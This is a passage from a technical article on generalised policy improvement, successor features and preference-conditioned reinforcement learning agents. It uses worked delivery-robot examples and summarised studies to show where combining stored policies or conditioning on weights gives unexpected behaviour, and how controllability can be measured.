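Some of this advantage could have come from keeping rewards and predictions separate rather than from GPI. To check, the researchers switched GPI off. The agent still started ahead of the older method but ended up earning reward at the same rate, whereas with GPI it stayed ahead. They also added fifteen worthless objects and random noise to the features, and performance declined gradually.

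Because the agent kept training throughout each task, these results show faster learning but don't isolate how well GPI does with new weights and no further training. A second experiment came closer to testing this, using a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach one of twelve targets. The agent trained on four of the targets for 200,000 steps each, and its performance on the other eight also improved. The features measured how close the arm was to each of the twelve targets, so the weights could express every test task exactly.

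The error bound is too loose to guarantee this success. Each task put a weight of 1 on one target and 0 on the rest, so every test task was a distance of √2 from every training task. With the arm's γ of 0.9, the bound allows a loss of at least 28. No reward exceeded 1, so no policy could have a value above 10.

### A good route that GPI overlooks

Suppose the delivery robot's route C now leads to a junction with three branches. One gives totals of (0.8, 0), another gives (0, 0.8) and the middle branch gives (0.6, 0.6), all discounted back to the depot. Routes A and B still give (1.0, 0) and (0, 1.0). The robot has two base policies, one trained only on parcels and one trained only on energy.

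At the depot, the parcel policy takes route A and the energy policy takes route B. Neither takes route C to the junction, but each policy's successor features for turning onto route C still reflect the branch it would take there. The parcel policy would take the branch worth (0.8, 0), and the energy policy would take the one worth (0, 0.8). An operator now sets equal weights.

| First move | Totals if the parcel policy follows | Totals if the energy policy follows | Value used by GPI | Best value available |
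|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0) | (1.0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 1.0) | (0, 1.0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

GPI takes A or B and gets 0.5, although the robot could get 0.6 by taking C and then the middle branch. The theorem still holds, because each base policy is worth 0.5 at these weights. There is no estimation error, since every number in the table is exact.

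The cause is that GPI computes each action's value as if the robot will follow a single base policy from the next step on, when in fact it will use GPI again. If the robot were at the junction, GPI would take the middle branch because its value of 0.6 is higher than 0.4, even though neither base policy would ever choose that branch. The value of 0.4 for route C is therefore lower than what the robot would actually get by going there.

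Several methods can correct this, but all need more computation or more training. The robot could learn the successor features of the combined policy. These would include the middle branch, so a second round of GPI would find the 0.6, but the robot would have to train again for the new weights. A robot with a model of its surroundings could instead look two moves ahead. *Reinforcement Learning* describes an extension of GPI that searches in this way, even with an approximate model.

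*Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) considers plans that follow one stored policy and later switch to another. To estimate a plan's value, the agent has to predict where it will be when it switches. The paper found that errors built up quickly when a model predicted one step at a time, while a model trained to predict distant states directly stayed accurate far into the future. Switching between policies would not help the robot, however, because neither of its two base policies takes the middle branch.

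The simplest fix is to store a better policy. A policy trained at equal weights takes route C and the middle branch, so its successor features give C a value of 0.6. They also give A a value of w₁ and B a value of 1 − w₁. The highest of these three values is the true optimum at every setting of the weights, so this policy alone is enough for the robot and does better here than the two that each specialise in a feature.

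### Sets of policies that cover every weighting

A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every choice of weights. For the robot with the junction, the smallest such set consists of route A, route B, and route C with the middle branch. GPI over a convex coverage set is always optimal, because one of the stored policies is optimal for the new weights and GPI does at least as well. An agent with such a set could also skip GPI and follow the stored policy with the highest value for those weights.

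Building a set like this requires choosing which weights to train on. Alegre and colleagues adapted an existing algorithm that tests only corner weights, which are the weights where the best stored policy changes and the extremes where one feature has all the weight.

Only the corner weights need checking, because if the stored policies fall short of the optimal value anywhere, they fall short most at a corner weight. Between two neighbouring corner weights, the same stored policy is best throughout, so the best stored value is a straight line. The optimal value is convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards, so the gap between it and the straight line is greatest at one end of the interval. Cheng proved in 1988 that the same holds with more features.

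For the robot with the junction, the algorithm needs five training runs:

| Run | Weights tested | Best stored value | Optimistic estimate | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | – | – | Route A |
| 2 | (0, 1) | – | – | Route B |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.0 | Route C, middle branch, worth 0.6 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.68 | Nothing better |
| 5 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.68 | Nothing better |

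After the first two runs, the stored policies tie at equal weights, the only corner weight left to test. The third run, trained there, finds the middle branch. The new policy ties with A at (0.6, 0.4) and with B at (0.4, 0.6), which gives two more corner weights. Training at these brings no improvement, so the set is complete.

The corner weight to test first is the one with the largest gap between the optimistic estimate and the best stored value. The estimate is the highest value a policy could have at those weights, given the optimal values already found at other weights. Before the third run, for example, the only known limit is that no policy exceeds 1.0 on either feature, so the estimate at equal weights is 1.0, the value of a policy with 1.0 on both. The order doesn't affect the final set, but it matters if the designer has to stop early. If the best stored policy at that point is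 within some margin of optimal for every choice of weights, GPI over the stored policies is within that margin too.

Alegre and colleagues tried the algorithm on a version of Deep Sea Treasure, the problem in which evenly spaced weightings had missed two of the ten best trade-offs. The algorithm had policies for all ten after 13 iterations, but with GPI the agent was already optimal for every weighting after the third iteration, with just three policies. On a robot arm with four target locations, the algorithm performed better after five iterations than the competing methods did after fifteen or more. The researchers used neural networks for the arm, so the guarantee of optimality held only approximately.

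### Why coverage sets become large

The number of policies in a convex coverage set can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a robot makes ten choices during a run, each between one unit of one feature and one unit of another. No feature appears in more than one choice, so there are 20 features. The best policy always picks the feature with the higher weight. Every combination of ten picks is uniquely optimal under some weights, so the coverage set needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. With 20 choices and 40 features, it would need more than a million.

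Alegre and colleagues acknowledge that the number of corner weights can also grow exponentially. They consider this manageable with only a few features. It becomes a serious obstacle with one feature per state, as in Dayan's successor representation.

GPI doesn't always need the whole set. The robot with ten choices could use any single base policy. The robot's current pick doesn't affect what it can collect later, so the base policy's future collections add the same amount to both options. The options therefore differ only in the weights of the two features on offer, and GPI always picks correctly. But at the junction, the value of route C depends on what the robot does after taking it, so a poor base policy gives a poor estimate. GPI can therefore save the most storage where early choices have little effect on later ones.

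### One base policy per feature

*Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates* (Alver and Precup, 2021) identifies conditions under which one base policy per feature is enough. Each base policy is trained with a positive weight on one feature and negative weights on all the others, so it learns to collect that feature and avoid the rest.

The researchers tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with red and green items. One set of base policies learned to collect one colour and avoid the other, with weights proportional to (−1, 1) and (1, −1). A second set learned to collect one colour and ignore the other, with weights of (0, 1) and (1, 0). They then used GPI with 17 new weightings, excluding any that made both colours undesirable.

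The first set did well on all 17. The second did badly when one colour was desirable and the other was not. A policy that is indifferent to green items picks some up on its way to the red ones, so its successor features poorly predict how many red items the agent could get while avoiding green. Adding three more policies to the first set brought no improvement, as the theory predicts.

The theory holds only under strict conditions, though. Each move must have a deterministic outcome, and rewards are added up without discounting, so an agent that collects everything slowly scores the same as one that does so quickly. The features must also be independent, meaning that at each step a feature is either zero or a fixed positive amount, and that in a single run the agent can visit every place that provides one feature without picking up any other.

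The robot with the junction does not meet the last condition, because taking route A rules out the parcels on route C. Training its base policies with weights of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) would not help, because they would take the same routes and branches as before and GPI would still value route C at 0.4. Alegre and colleagues also found that the method performed poorly in a four-room environment with discounted rewards, which they attribute to the discounting.

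A newer way to reduce the number of base policies is to let a second learned policy choose, in each state, which weights to give to GPI. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) prove in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that such an agent can be optimal for every linear reward with no more base policies than a convex coverage set contains. On Minecart, a standard test problem with three features, it was close to optimal with only two or three base policies. In a robotic-arm task, its advantage over GPI with the corner-weight algorithm grew as the number of features rose from two to eight. Learning the second policy took half of the training budget in these experiments.

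## Why the combined policy can behave unlike any policy it was built from

GPI compares actions rather than whole policies, so it can take an action that none of the base policies would take in the same state. This ability accounts for much of its usefulness, but it also means that an operator who has watched every base policy may still not know what the combined policy will do.

### How a second-best action can come first

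Suppose the delivery robot has its original three routes, where route C has no junction and gives totals of 0.8 on both features. The robot has two base policies. The parcel policy, trained with weights of (1, 0), always takes route A, and the energy policy, trained with weights of (0, 1), always takes route B. An operator now sets equal weights.

| Route | Value at the parcel policy's weights | Value at the energy policy's weights | Value at equal weights |
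|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Route C ranks second at both sets of training weights and first at equal weights, so GPI takes C there, although neither base policy would choose it. GPI does the same whenever the weight on parcels is between 0.2 and 0.8. For 60% of the scale, then, the robot drives a route that nobody would have seen by watching the base policies.

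The robot can estimate the value of route C because successor features also cover actions that the policy would not take. But to learn the parcel policy's entry for C, the robot must have tried C during training, perhaps while exploring at random. Otherwise its network has to extrapolate the entry from similar situations.

A combined policy can also be new in a milder way, when each of its actions matches some base policy but no base policy produces the whole sequence. In the commute that Barreto and colleagues used to explain GPI, the agent knows three routes to the office: one past café A, one past café B, and a long one that goes through a park to café A and then on to café B. The weights on distance, coffee and food are −1.5, 1 and 1. At home, the direct route past café A has the highest value, so the agent sets off along it. At café A it compares its options again, and continuing to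 café B, as the park route does, now has the highest value. The agent therefore walks from home directly to café A, then to café B and then to the office, which is not one of the three routes it knew.

An agent that only switched between its base policies could produce that walk, but not the delivery robot's choice of C, because no base policy takes C at the depot. As Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Option Keyboard*, GPI can choose an action that differs from that of every base policy, so switching between those policies cannot reproduce it.

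### Other ways of combining policies

The most direct way to blend two policies is to average their action probabilities. At equal weights, the robot would take A half the time, B half the time and never C, for an average value of 0.5. Averaging can also do worse than either policy alone. The Option Keyboard paper gives the example of two skills that grasp the same object in different ways. A robot hand that mixes the two grasps may fail to pick up the object, although both skills had the same goal. Adding the parameters of two policy networks has the same weakness, since nothing ensures that the resulting network pursues either goal.

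Another approach is to add the policies' value functions, which estimate how much of each policy's own reward the agent can earn after each action. The agent multiplies these estimates by the new weights, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) points out that if the base policies are softmax policies, this amounts to multiplying their action probabilities. At a temperature of 0.1, each of the robot's base policies gives its favourite route a probability of about 88% and route C about 12%. Averaging the two policies leaves C at 12%. Multiplying them (with each raised to the power of its weight, 0.5) increases C to 91%, because C is the only route to which both policies give a reasonable probability.

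So on the original routes, adding value functions finds C just as GPI does. The two methods differ when the robot has further choices to make. Adding value functions gives an action the value it would have if the robot could go on to earn both the best possible parcel total and the best possible energy total. This overestimates the action's value whenever the two aims conflict. GPI can instead underestimate an action's value, as the previous section showed.

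The next table shows what the robot would actually get at equal weights in three versions of the problem. In the second, route C leads to the junction from the previous section, with branches worth (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.6). In the third, the middle branch is closed.

| Method | C gives (0.8, 0.8) | C leads to three branches | C leads to two branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching between base policies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
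| Averaging action probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adding value functions | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| GPI | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best possible | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Adding value functions gives route C a value of 0.8 in all three versions. With three branches, this error happens to help, because the robot drives to the junction, finds the middle branch and does better than with GPI. With two branches, the robot drives to the junction and can get only 0.4, which is less than either base policy would have earned. GPI doesn't find the middle branch, but it never earns less than 0.5.

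Hunt and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined pairs of tasks with equal weights on an eight-by-eight grid where the agent moves diagonally. When one task rewarded going left and the other going right, GPI did well because the best plan was close to one of the base policies. Adding value functions did badly because the agent failed to commit to a direction. When the tasks rewarded going left and going up, the agent could do both at once. Adding value functions worked well on this pair, while GPI did not consistently take advantage of the overlap. Both methods did poorly on a third pair, which the researchers call "tricky". Each task had its own high rewards in one corner of the grid, and both tasks had slightly lower rewards in the opposite corner. The best plan was to go to the shared corner, which neither base policy would do.

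The tricky task was then adapted for simulated bodies. Two targets each gave a reward of 1 on one task and 0 on the other, and a third gave 0.75 on both. With GPI, a jointed arm mostly reached for one of the two single-task targets, and a point moving on a plane also did not go to the shared target, but a four-legged "ant" almost always did. The payoffs and weights were the same in each case, so an operator could not have used them to predict whether the compromise would appear. GPI's results also depended noticeably on the temperature.

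Hunt and colleagues propose a correction to adding value functions. The agent learns how much the two base policies will disagree in future after each action, and subtracts an amount based on this from the sum. With exact estimates, the corrected values are optimal for any weighting of the two tasks. In their experiments, the correction led the agent to the shared target on all of the bodies. However, the agent must learn an additional function for each pair of base policies, and the estimation becomes much harder when the agent combines more than two policies.

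### Avoiding food without having practised it

A negative weight is a demanding test for GPI because the agent must avoid something that its base policies may have learned only to seek or ignore. Barreto and colleagues tested this in a 2020 article with an agent that moved around a ten-by-ten grid containing ten objects, each either coffee or food. Picking up an object earned a reward that depended on its type, and another object then appeared at a random location. The agent learned one policy that sought coffee and another that sought food. The researchers then gave coffee a positive weight and food a negative one.

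A small example shows how the agent can avoid food under these weights. Suppose there is food one step to its right and coffee three steps to its right, in the same row. Counting only these two objects, with γ = 0.9 and weights of 1 for coffee and −1 for food, the coffee policy's successor features give the following values:

| First move | Coffee total | Food total | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, onto the food | 0.81 | 1.0 | −0.19 |
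| Up, around the food | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |

Either base policy on its own would go right, the coffee policy because the detour's two extra steps would lower its coffee total, and the food policy to get the food. GPI goes up instead. Neither base policy learned to avoid food, but the coffee policy's successor features include how much food the agent would pick up after each move, so with a negative weight on food, the detour scores higher. (The table assumes that after moving up, the coffee policy would continue along the upper row before coming back down.)

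Barreto and colleagues found that the agent performed reasonably well on this task immediately. A Q-learning agent that learned from scratch began with a very low reward, improved slowly and eventually overtook it. These results are averages over 100 runs. The researchers also varied the weights, from settings where the agent should seek both objects to ones where it should avoid one and ignore the other. The agent reused the same two policies for every setting, while Q-learning had to start again each time.

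Alver and Precup's results, described in the previous section, are less favourable to this kind of base policy, but the two studies used different comparisons. Barreto and colleagues showed that the agent did far better than an untrained learner, while Alver and Precup compared it with an agent whose base policies had practised avoidance.

### Walking in directions the robot never trained on

The Option Keyboard paper tests GPI on a simulated four-legged robot that is much harder to control. Each action sets the torque at eight motorized joints. The researchers trained three base policies for ten million steps in total, rewarding one for speed in each of the directions 0°, 120° and 240°. The features were the robot's velocities along the two axes of the floor, so a preference vector with two entries could specify any direction.

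Suppose the operator wants the robot to walk at 60°, halfway between two of the trained directions, 0° and 120°. If every base policy walks at the same speed, the policies for 0° and 120° each progress towards 60° at half that speed. Alternating between them would produce a zigzag in the right direction, also at half speed. To go faster, the robot has to move its legs in a way that neither policy would.

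To find out how often this happened, the researchers sampled 100,000 random directions and examined the torques GPI chose. They counted an action as a base policy's if its value was within 0.15 of that policy's own action, and otherwise as a combination. The robot mostly used the base policies' actions near the three trained directions. It used more combined actions the further the requested direction was from those three.

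The main task was to reach a target that moved to a new place each time the robot arrived. A second learner chose which direction the robot should walk, and the base policies turned that direction into torques. The learner did clearly better when it could request new directions than when it could only pick one of the three base policies. It learned more slowly with eight directions to choose from than with four, but performed better in the end.

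Barreto and colleagues then replaced GPI with the method of adding value functions, and the robot did worse. That method was designed for base policies trained with an entropy bonus, so the researchers trained six such sets, with bonuses of different sizes, and kept the set on which the method performed best. GPI still did better, both with those base policies and with those trained without the bonus.

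Scores on the moving-target task partly reflect how well the second learner chooses directions, and that learner can also correct a walk that drifts off course. In a separate test that avoids this problem, the researchers drew 10,000 random pairs of a starting state and a preference vector, let the robot walk for 60 simulated seconds and measured how far it got in the requested direction. The robot appeared to get farther when it used GPI than when it added value functions. This advantage may be specific to this kind of task, since Hunt and colleagues found that each method did better on some pairs of tasks.

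### What testing the base policies does not cover

The GPI theorem guarantees a minimum score, but that score depends only on the features. Suppose route C passes a hospital, and noise is not a feature. An engineer could watch the parcel policy and the energy policy for a thousand runs each without recording a complaint, because neither goes near the hospital. At equal weights, the combined policy would take route C on every run. It would score 0.8 rather than 0.5, which is consistent with the theorem.

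The noise would be a problem even if the designer had trained a single policy at equal weights, because the fault is in the choice of features. With GPI, the problem can first appear after testing, when someone changes the weights without further training.

*Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (Zhao and Li, 2026) reports an effect of this kind in an experiment where two agents collect resources on a five-by-five grid for 40 steps. The features record what the agents collect, but not whether they collide, and an agent loses 2 points for each collision. Zhao and Li varied the chance of a collision when both agents head for the same cell, and compared three methods. The first chose both agents' actions together by GPI. The second followed whichever stored joint policy had the highest value in the current state, so both agents' actions always came from the same policy. The third let each agent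 use GPI separately. The table gives the average total score, including the penalty, in a task where the agents compete for the same area.

| Chance of collision | Actions of the best stored joint policy | GPI over joint actions | Separate GPI for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.52 | 32.59 | 38.77 |
| 0.25 | 31.36 | 31.71 | 29.96 |
| 0.5 | 31.27 | 30.65 | 21.04 |
| 1 | 31.24 | 28.62 | 7.07 |

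When collisions are impossible, the freedom to take new actions helps GPI over joint actions score about 3% higher than the stored actions. When collisions are certain, it scores about 8% lower. The values it uses are the same in both cases because the features do not register collisions. Each result averages only three evaluation runs, but the decline is steady and much larger than the variation between runs. Separate GPI declines far more, with both the best and the worst scores in the table.

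The theorem still holds here, because its guarantee covers only the weighted features, and these scores include something else. But an operator would be wrong to read "never worse than any stored policy" as a promise about the agents' overall performance.

### Why GPI favours overestimated actions

With learned successor features, even the weighted score can be worse than expected, because a single overestimate can make GPI choose the wrong action. The more estimates GPI compares, the more likely this becomes. Suppose one familiar action is worth 0.6 and the agent's estimate of it is exact. The agent also has ten estimates for unfamiliar actions, all of which are really worth 0.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that at least one of the ten exceeds 0.6 is about 82%, so the agent usually takes a worse action. With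 five such estimates, the chance is 58%. Storing more base policies therefore has a drawback, because each one adds another set of estimates that might be too high.

The agent tends to have the least data on the new actions that make GPI useful. A base policy spends most of its training taking actions that suit its own weights, so its value estimates are usually most accurate for those actions. Its estimates for other actions depend on occasional exploration or on extrapolation by the network. Hunt and colleagues trained each value function on the experience of all the base policies, partly to make it accurate in states that only some of them visit, but this does not help in states that none of them visit.

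Weights far from the training weights make the problem worse, because they can expose errors that had no effect before. Suppose the robot has a fourth route along a side street, which it rarely tried in training. The street's true totals are (0.8, 0.1), but the parcel policy's successor features give them as (0.8, 0.9). At the parcel policy's own weights of (1, 0), the energy error has no effect because energy has zero weight, and the street's value of 0.8 is below route A's 1.0. At equal weights, the robot values the street at 0.85, chooses it over route C and gets 0.45, less than the 0.5 either base policy would have earned.

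When a feature's weight is negative, underestimates of its total, rather than overestimates, make an action look too good. If the agent is supposed to avoid food, and the network was trained on few examples of what follows a move and predicts a food total near zero for it, that move would look safe.

*Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (2023) applies the error bound from the previous section to an agent that learns its features, successor features and weights together. This version of the bound multiplies the error in the successor features by the length of the new weight vector. The risk comes from new weights that put more emphasis on features the agent predicts poorly, because length alone does not change what the robot does.

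### What an operator can check before changing the weights

A defender of GPI could reply that an operator can calculate a minimum score for the combined policy under any new weights before the robot moves. The feature totals of each stored policy are already known, so the operator can compute how each one would score under those weights. If the estimates are accurate, the combined policy will score at least as high as the best of them. Few other ways of changing an agent's behaviour provide such a minimum.

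But the operator can't tell from a minimum score what the robot will do. At equal weights, the check gives 0.5 for each base policy, and it would give the same result if route C did not exist. The operator could find route C by computing which action GPI would choose at the depot. For a longer run, the operator would have to repeat that calculation in every state the robot reaches, which amounts to running the combined policy in a simulator. In a simulator, the operator might also notice things the features leave out, such as the noise outside the hospital. The score check can't reveal these omissions, and it can't catch an error in the successor features, because it relies on the same estimates.

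Stored scores are also accurate only if everything else in the environment behaves as it did in training. Zhao and Li construct a two-agent example in which this condition fails even though the features record every reward. One agent chooses an action with a stored score of 134, which is correct as long as its teammate follows the stored policy. But the teammate also uses GPI and departs from that policy, so the first agent gets only 93. Together they earn 268, while the best stored joint policy would have earned 287. A single controller choosing both actions by GPI from the same stored policies would have earned 321.

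If an optimal agent behaves the same way under two preference vectors, it also behaves that way under every vector between them. A GPI policy may not, so an operator, who can't simulate every possible vector, can't safely infer the robot's behavior between two settings from tests at those settings. For example, a depot might have only two exits. One leads directly to totals of (0.6, 0.6), and the other leads to a junction with branches worth (0.8, 0), (0, 0.8) and (1, 1). The designer has trained the two base policies with weights of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), as Alver and Precup recommend, so both go to the junction and each takes the branch that offers only its own feature.

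- At weights of (0.9, 0.1), GPI values the junction at 0.72 and the direct exit at 0.6. The robot goes to the junction, where it discovers that the best branch is (1, 1) and takes it.
- At (0.1, 0.9), the calculation is the mirror image, and the robot does exactly the same thing.
- At (0.5, 0.5), GPI values the junction at only 0.4, so the robot takes the direct exit.

In tests at the two outer settings, the robot would behave identically and get a perfect score of 1, but at equal weights it behaves differently and gets 0.6.

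Designers can also limit what the combined policy may do. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (2022) treats safety as a separate constraint when it reuses stored policies, instead of relying on the weights to balance it against everything else. The method works only with discrete actions. It also depends on useful successor features, so it does not protect against harms that nobody measures.

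A stricter limit is to allow only actions that some base policy would take in the current state. Zhao and Li use this rule for the stored-action column in their results. In each state, the agent finds the base policy with the highest value under the current weights and takes the action that policy would take. Zhao and Li prove that the result is still at least as good as every base policy if the values are exact. The agent can still combine the base policies' actions in a new order, as the commuter did between the two cafés, and reach states where nobody has tested it.

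The restriction would keep the delivery robot away from the hospital and lower its score at equal weights from 0.8 to 0.5. On the coffee grid, the agent could no longer avoid the food in the example above. Both base policies step right, onto the food, so the agent would have to as well, however negative the weight on food.

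## Training one network to obey any weights, and testing whether it does

With GPI, the agent's behaviour at new weights depends on which base policies it has stored. A designer can avoid this by training a preference-conditioned policy, a single network that takes the weights as input alongside the state. The operator can then change the weights without retraining the agent or storing a set of policies. However, nothing forces the network to use the weights. It can learn to act in much the same way whatever they are, and some of the standard scores would not show this.

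### How the training works

A common recipe adapts proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one update:

1. At the start of each run, draw a weight vector at random, with all combinations of non-negative weights that sum to one equally likely. Keep it for the whole run.
2. At every step, give the policy network the state and the weights, take the action it selects and record the reward features as a vector.
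3. Give the same inputs to a value network, which predicts a separate total for each feature.
4. For each action, subtract the predicted totals from an estimate of what the agent went on to collect. The differences are called advantages, and there is one per feature.
5. Multiply the advantages by the run's weights and add them up. If the sum is positive, make that action more likely in that state under those weights. If it is negative, make the action less likely.

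The value network also learns from each batch of runs, and the cycle repeats with new weights. The network predicts unweighted totals but still needs the weights as an input, because the totals depend on how the policy will act later.

Suppose the value network predicts totals of 0.7 for parcels and 0.4 for energy at the depot, whatever the preference weights. The delivery robot takes route A and gets 1.0 for parcels and 0 for energy, so the advantages are 0.3 and −0.4. If the weights for that run were (0.9, 0.1), the weighted advantage is 0.27 − 0.04 = 0.23, and route A becomes more likely. If the weights were (0.5, 0.5), the weighted advantage is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, and route A becomes less likely. To make route A more likely under the first weights and less likely under the second, the policy has to use the preference weights it receives as input.

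Unlike GPI, this kind of policy does not compare alternatives before each action, so it has no guaranteed minimum score. An operator might get a better score under the weights they care about by entering different weights into the policy.

### Earlier networks that took weights as an input

Tom Schaul and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a value network could take a description of the task as an input. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, applied the idea to successor features. Their network receives a state, an action and a vector z, and predicts the feature totals of the policy that is optimal for weights z. The agent then scores those totals with the weights w that it actually has:

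Q(s, a, w, z) = w·ψ(s, a, z)

Separating z from w lets the agent use GPI without a fixed set of policies. It can pick any list of vectors z, use the network to score actions under each corresponding policy, and take the action with the highest score. The method reduces to an ordinary network conditioned on the weights if the list contains only w, and to GPI as described earlier if it contains only the training weights.

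In the version of the robot's problem where route C leads to a junction, GPI with two specialised policies missed the middle branch. An accurate network would find that branch at equal weights, because with z = (0.5, 0.5) it would predict totals of 0.6 and 0.6 for route C.

Including w itself in the list removes the part of Borsa and colleagues' error bound that comes from the distance between old and new weights. The rest of the bound depends on the largest prediction error for any policy on the list, so a long list can make the bound worse.

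Neural networks tend to produce outputs that change smoothly with their inputs, but the feature totals of the best policy can jump as the weights change. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, found that this made training difficult, so they first trained the network to match the vector of totals, then gradually shifted to matching the weighted sum.

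Their method, envelope Q-learning, also uses what the network has learned for one weighting to improve its estimates for others. Suppose the robot is updating its equal-weights estimate for a move that ends at the depot. Given equal weights, the network so far predicts only route A's totals, which score 0.5. Given weights of (0.7, 0.3), it already predicts route C's totals of 0.8 and 0.8. An ordinary update would use the 0.5. The envelope update also scores the totals predicted for other weightings at equal weights, and uses route C's 0.8 because it is higher. GPI makes the same comparison when choosing an action, but envelope Q-learning makes it during training. In Super Mario Bros. with random weights, Yang and colleagues report that envelope Q-learning did about twice as well on average as the ordinary update.

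They also reuse each stored step of experience with newly drawn weights. This is valid because the weights do not affect what happens after an action or which features the agent receives.

### Adjusting a robot after training

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi et al., 2025) used the PPO recipe to train a simulated humanoid and a real two-legged robot to copy recorded human movements. Six of its seven reward features measure how closely the character matches the recording, for example in its upper-body joints, feet or velocity, and the seventh measures smoothness. These aims conflict because recordings fitted to a different body often contain movements that the body can't physically perform.

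Each of the seven features also includes the same constant bonus for not falling over. Since the weights sum to one, the bonus adds the same amount to the total reward under every weighting, so an operator cannot accidentally remove it. A designer could protect any measured behaviour this way, although other features might still outweigh the bonus.

Training took about five days per character. When the researchers then had the robot perform a dance, its joints shook much more than in simulation. They reduced the shaking by raising the weight on smoothness. No fixed weights were adequate for a double pirouette, which needed a high weight on velocity at the start, to build up enough spin, and a high weight on smoothness at the end. Finding these settings took about a day of trials on the robot, whereas retraining for each trial would have taken more than a day per trial.

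Alegre and colleagues also trained a second policy to set the weights from moment to moment. In simulation, it reduced the humanoid's average joint error from 10.02 degrees with fixed, equal weights to 9.55 degrees. An operator can inspect the weights it chooses to get some idea of what it is prioritising.

When the researchers scored both agents with equal weights, the agent trained only for those weights learned faster than the one trained to obey any weights, and it was still somewhat ahead at the end of training. They expect longer training to narrow the gap. Their evidence that the weights work as intended comes mostly from demonstrations, except for smoothness, which they tested at three different weights over 32,768 simulated episodes each. They found that smoothness increased with its weight.

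### Scores that miss disobedience

Researchers usually evaluate preference-conditioned agents by hypervolume and expected utility. With two features, the agent's totals at each test weighting give one point on a plot. A rectangle stretches from a fixed reference point to each of these points, and the hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover together. Expected utility is the average weighted score over many weightings. De las Heras Molins and colleagues argue that neither measures controllability, the degree to which a change in the weights produces the intended change in behaviour.

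Three imaginary delivery robots show why. The obedient robot always takes the best route for its weights. The stubborn robot always takes route C. The contrary robot swaps routes A and B, taking A when the weight on parcels is below 0.2 and B when it is above 0.8. The table compares them at ten weights on parcels, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. The reference point for the hypervolume is (−0.1, −0.1).

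| Robot | Hypervolume | Expected utility, best result in the set | Expected utility, route actually taken | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Stubborn | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Undefined |
| Contrary | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.52 | −0.88 |

The contrary robot has the same hypervolume as the obedient one because hypervolume doesn't depend on which weights led to which result. It also has the same expected utility in the version that de las Heras Molins and colleagues criticise. That version uses the best-scoring result in the agent's whole set for each weighting, as if the agent would reliably pick it.

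Averaging the scores of the routes actually taken exposes the contrary robot but barely penalises the stubborn one, which scores 0.80 by always taking the same good compromise route.

The last column uses the measure that de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose, Spearman's rank correlation, computed separately for each feature. Rank the test weightings by their weight on feature i, rank them again by the total of feature i that the agent collected, and compare the two rankings:

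ρᵢ = cov(R(wᵢ), R(vᵢ)) / (σ(R(wᵢ)) × σ(R(vᵢ)))

Here R gives the ranks, cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if they are reversed and near 0 if they are unrelated. It is undefined if the total never changes, as with the stubborn robot.

Even a perfect agent can score below 1. The obedient robot scores 0.88 because it takes route C in six of the ten tests, so six different weights give the same total. If its best route changed only between the lowest two of the ten weights, it would score 0.52 even though it took the best route in every test. A modest correlation can therefore result from poor training or from a range of weights over which the best behaviour stays the same.

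### Results in three games

De las Heras Molins and colleagues tested their measure on Tetris, a game of Snake with 256 snakes on one grid, and a simplified multiplayer battle arena (MOBA) with two teams of five. In each game they compared a preference-conditioned agent with two agents that never received the weights. They trained one of these with ordinary PPO on a single fixed reward and the other on a reward whose weights changed. They trained 30 agents per method, kept the best and tested at 30 evenly spaced weight vectors.

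In the MOBA and Snake, ordinary PPO had the highest hypervolume and expected utility, even though it could not respond to the weights. The gap was large in the MOBA, where PPO had a hypervolume of 1.33 against 0.37 for the conditioned agent, and an expected utility of 2.31 against 1.69. In Tetris, the conditioned agent scored highest on both measures.

These scores are still informative because the expected utility here favors the conditioned agent by counting its best result at each weighting, and it still came out behind in the MOBA. An operator with typical weights would probably have done better there with the agent that ignored them. The conditioned agent seems to have lost some skill in becoming more obedient to the weights.

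The rank correlations for the conditioned agent varied widely:

| Game | Feature | Reward per event | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clearing several lines at once | Up to 1 | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Dropping pieces quickly | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotating pieces | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| MOBA | Gaining experience | 0.00169 | 0.74 |
| MOBA | Dying | −1 | 0.52 |
| MOBA | Destroying towers | 4.53 | 0.06 |
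| Snake | Dying | −1 | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eating food | 0.1 | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eating dead snakes | 0.01 | −0.66 |

A positive correlation for dying means the agent loses less reward through death when the weight on that penalty rises. All the correlations are statistically significant except those for towers and food.

The Tetris agent followed all three weights fairly well. In one game, the researchers moved all the weight to rotation halfway through, and after a short delay the agent began to rotate pieces much more often. They attribute the delay to the network's memory of earlier steps.

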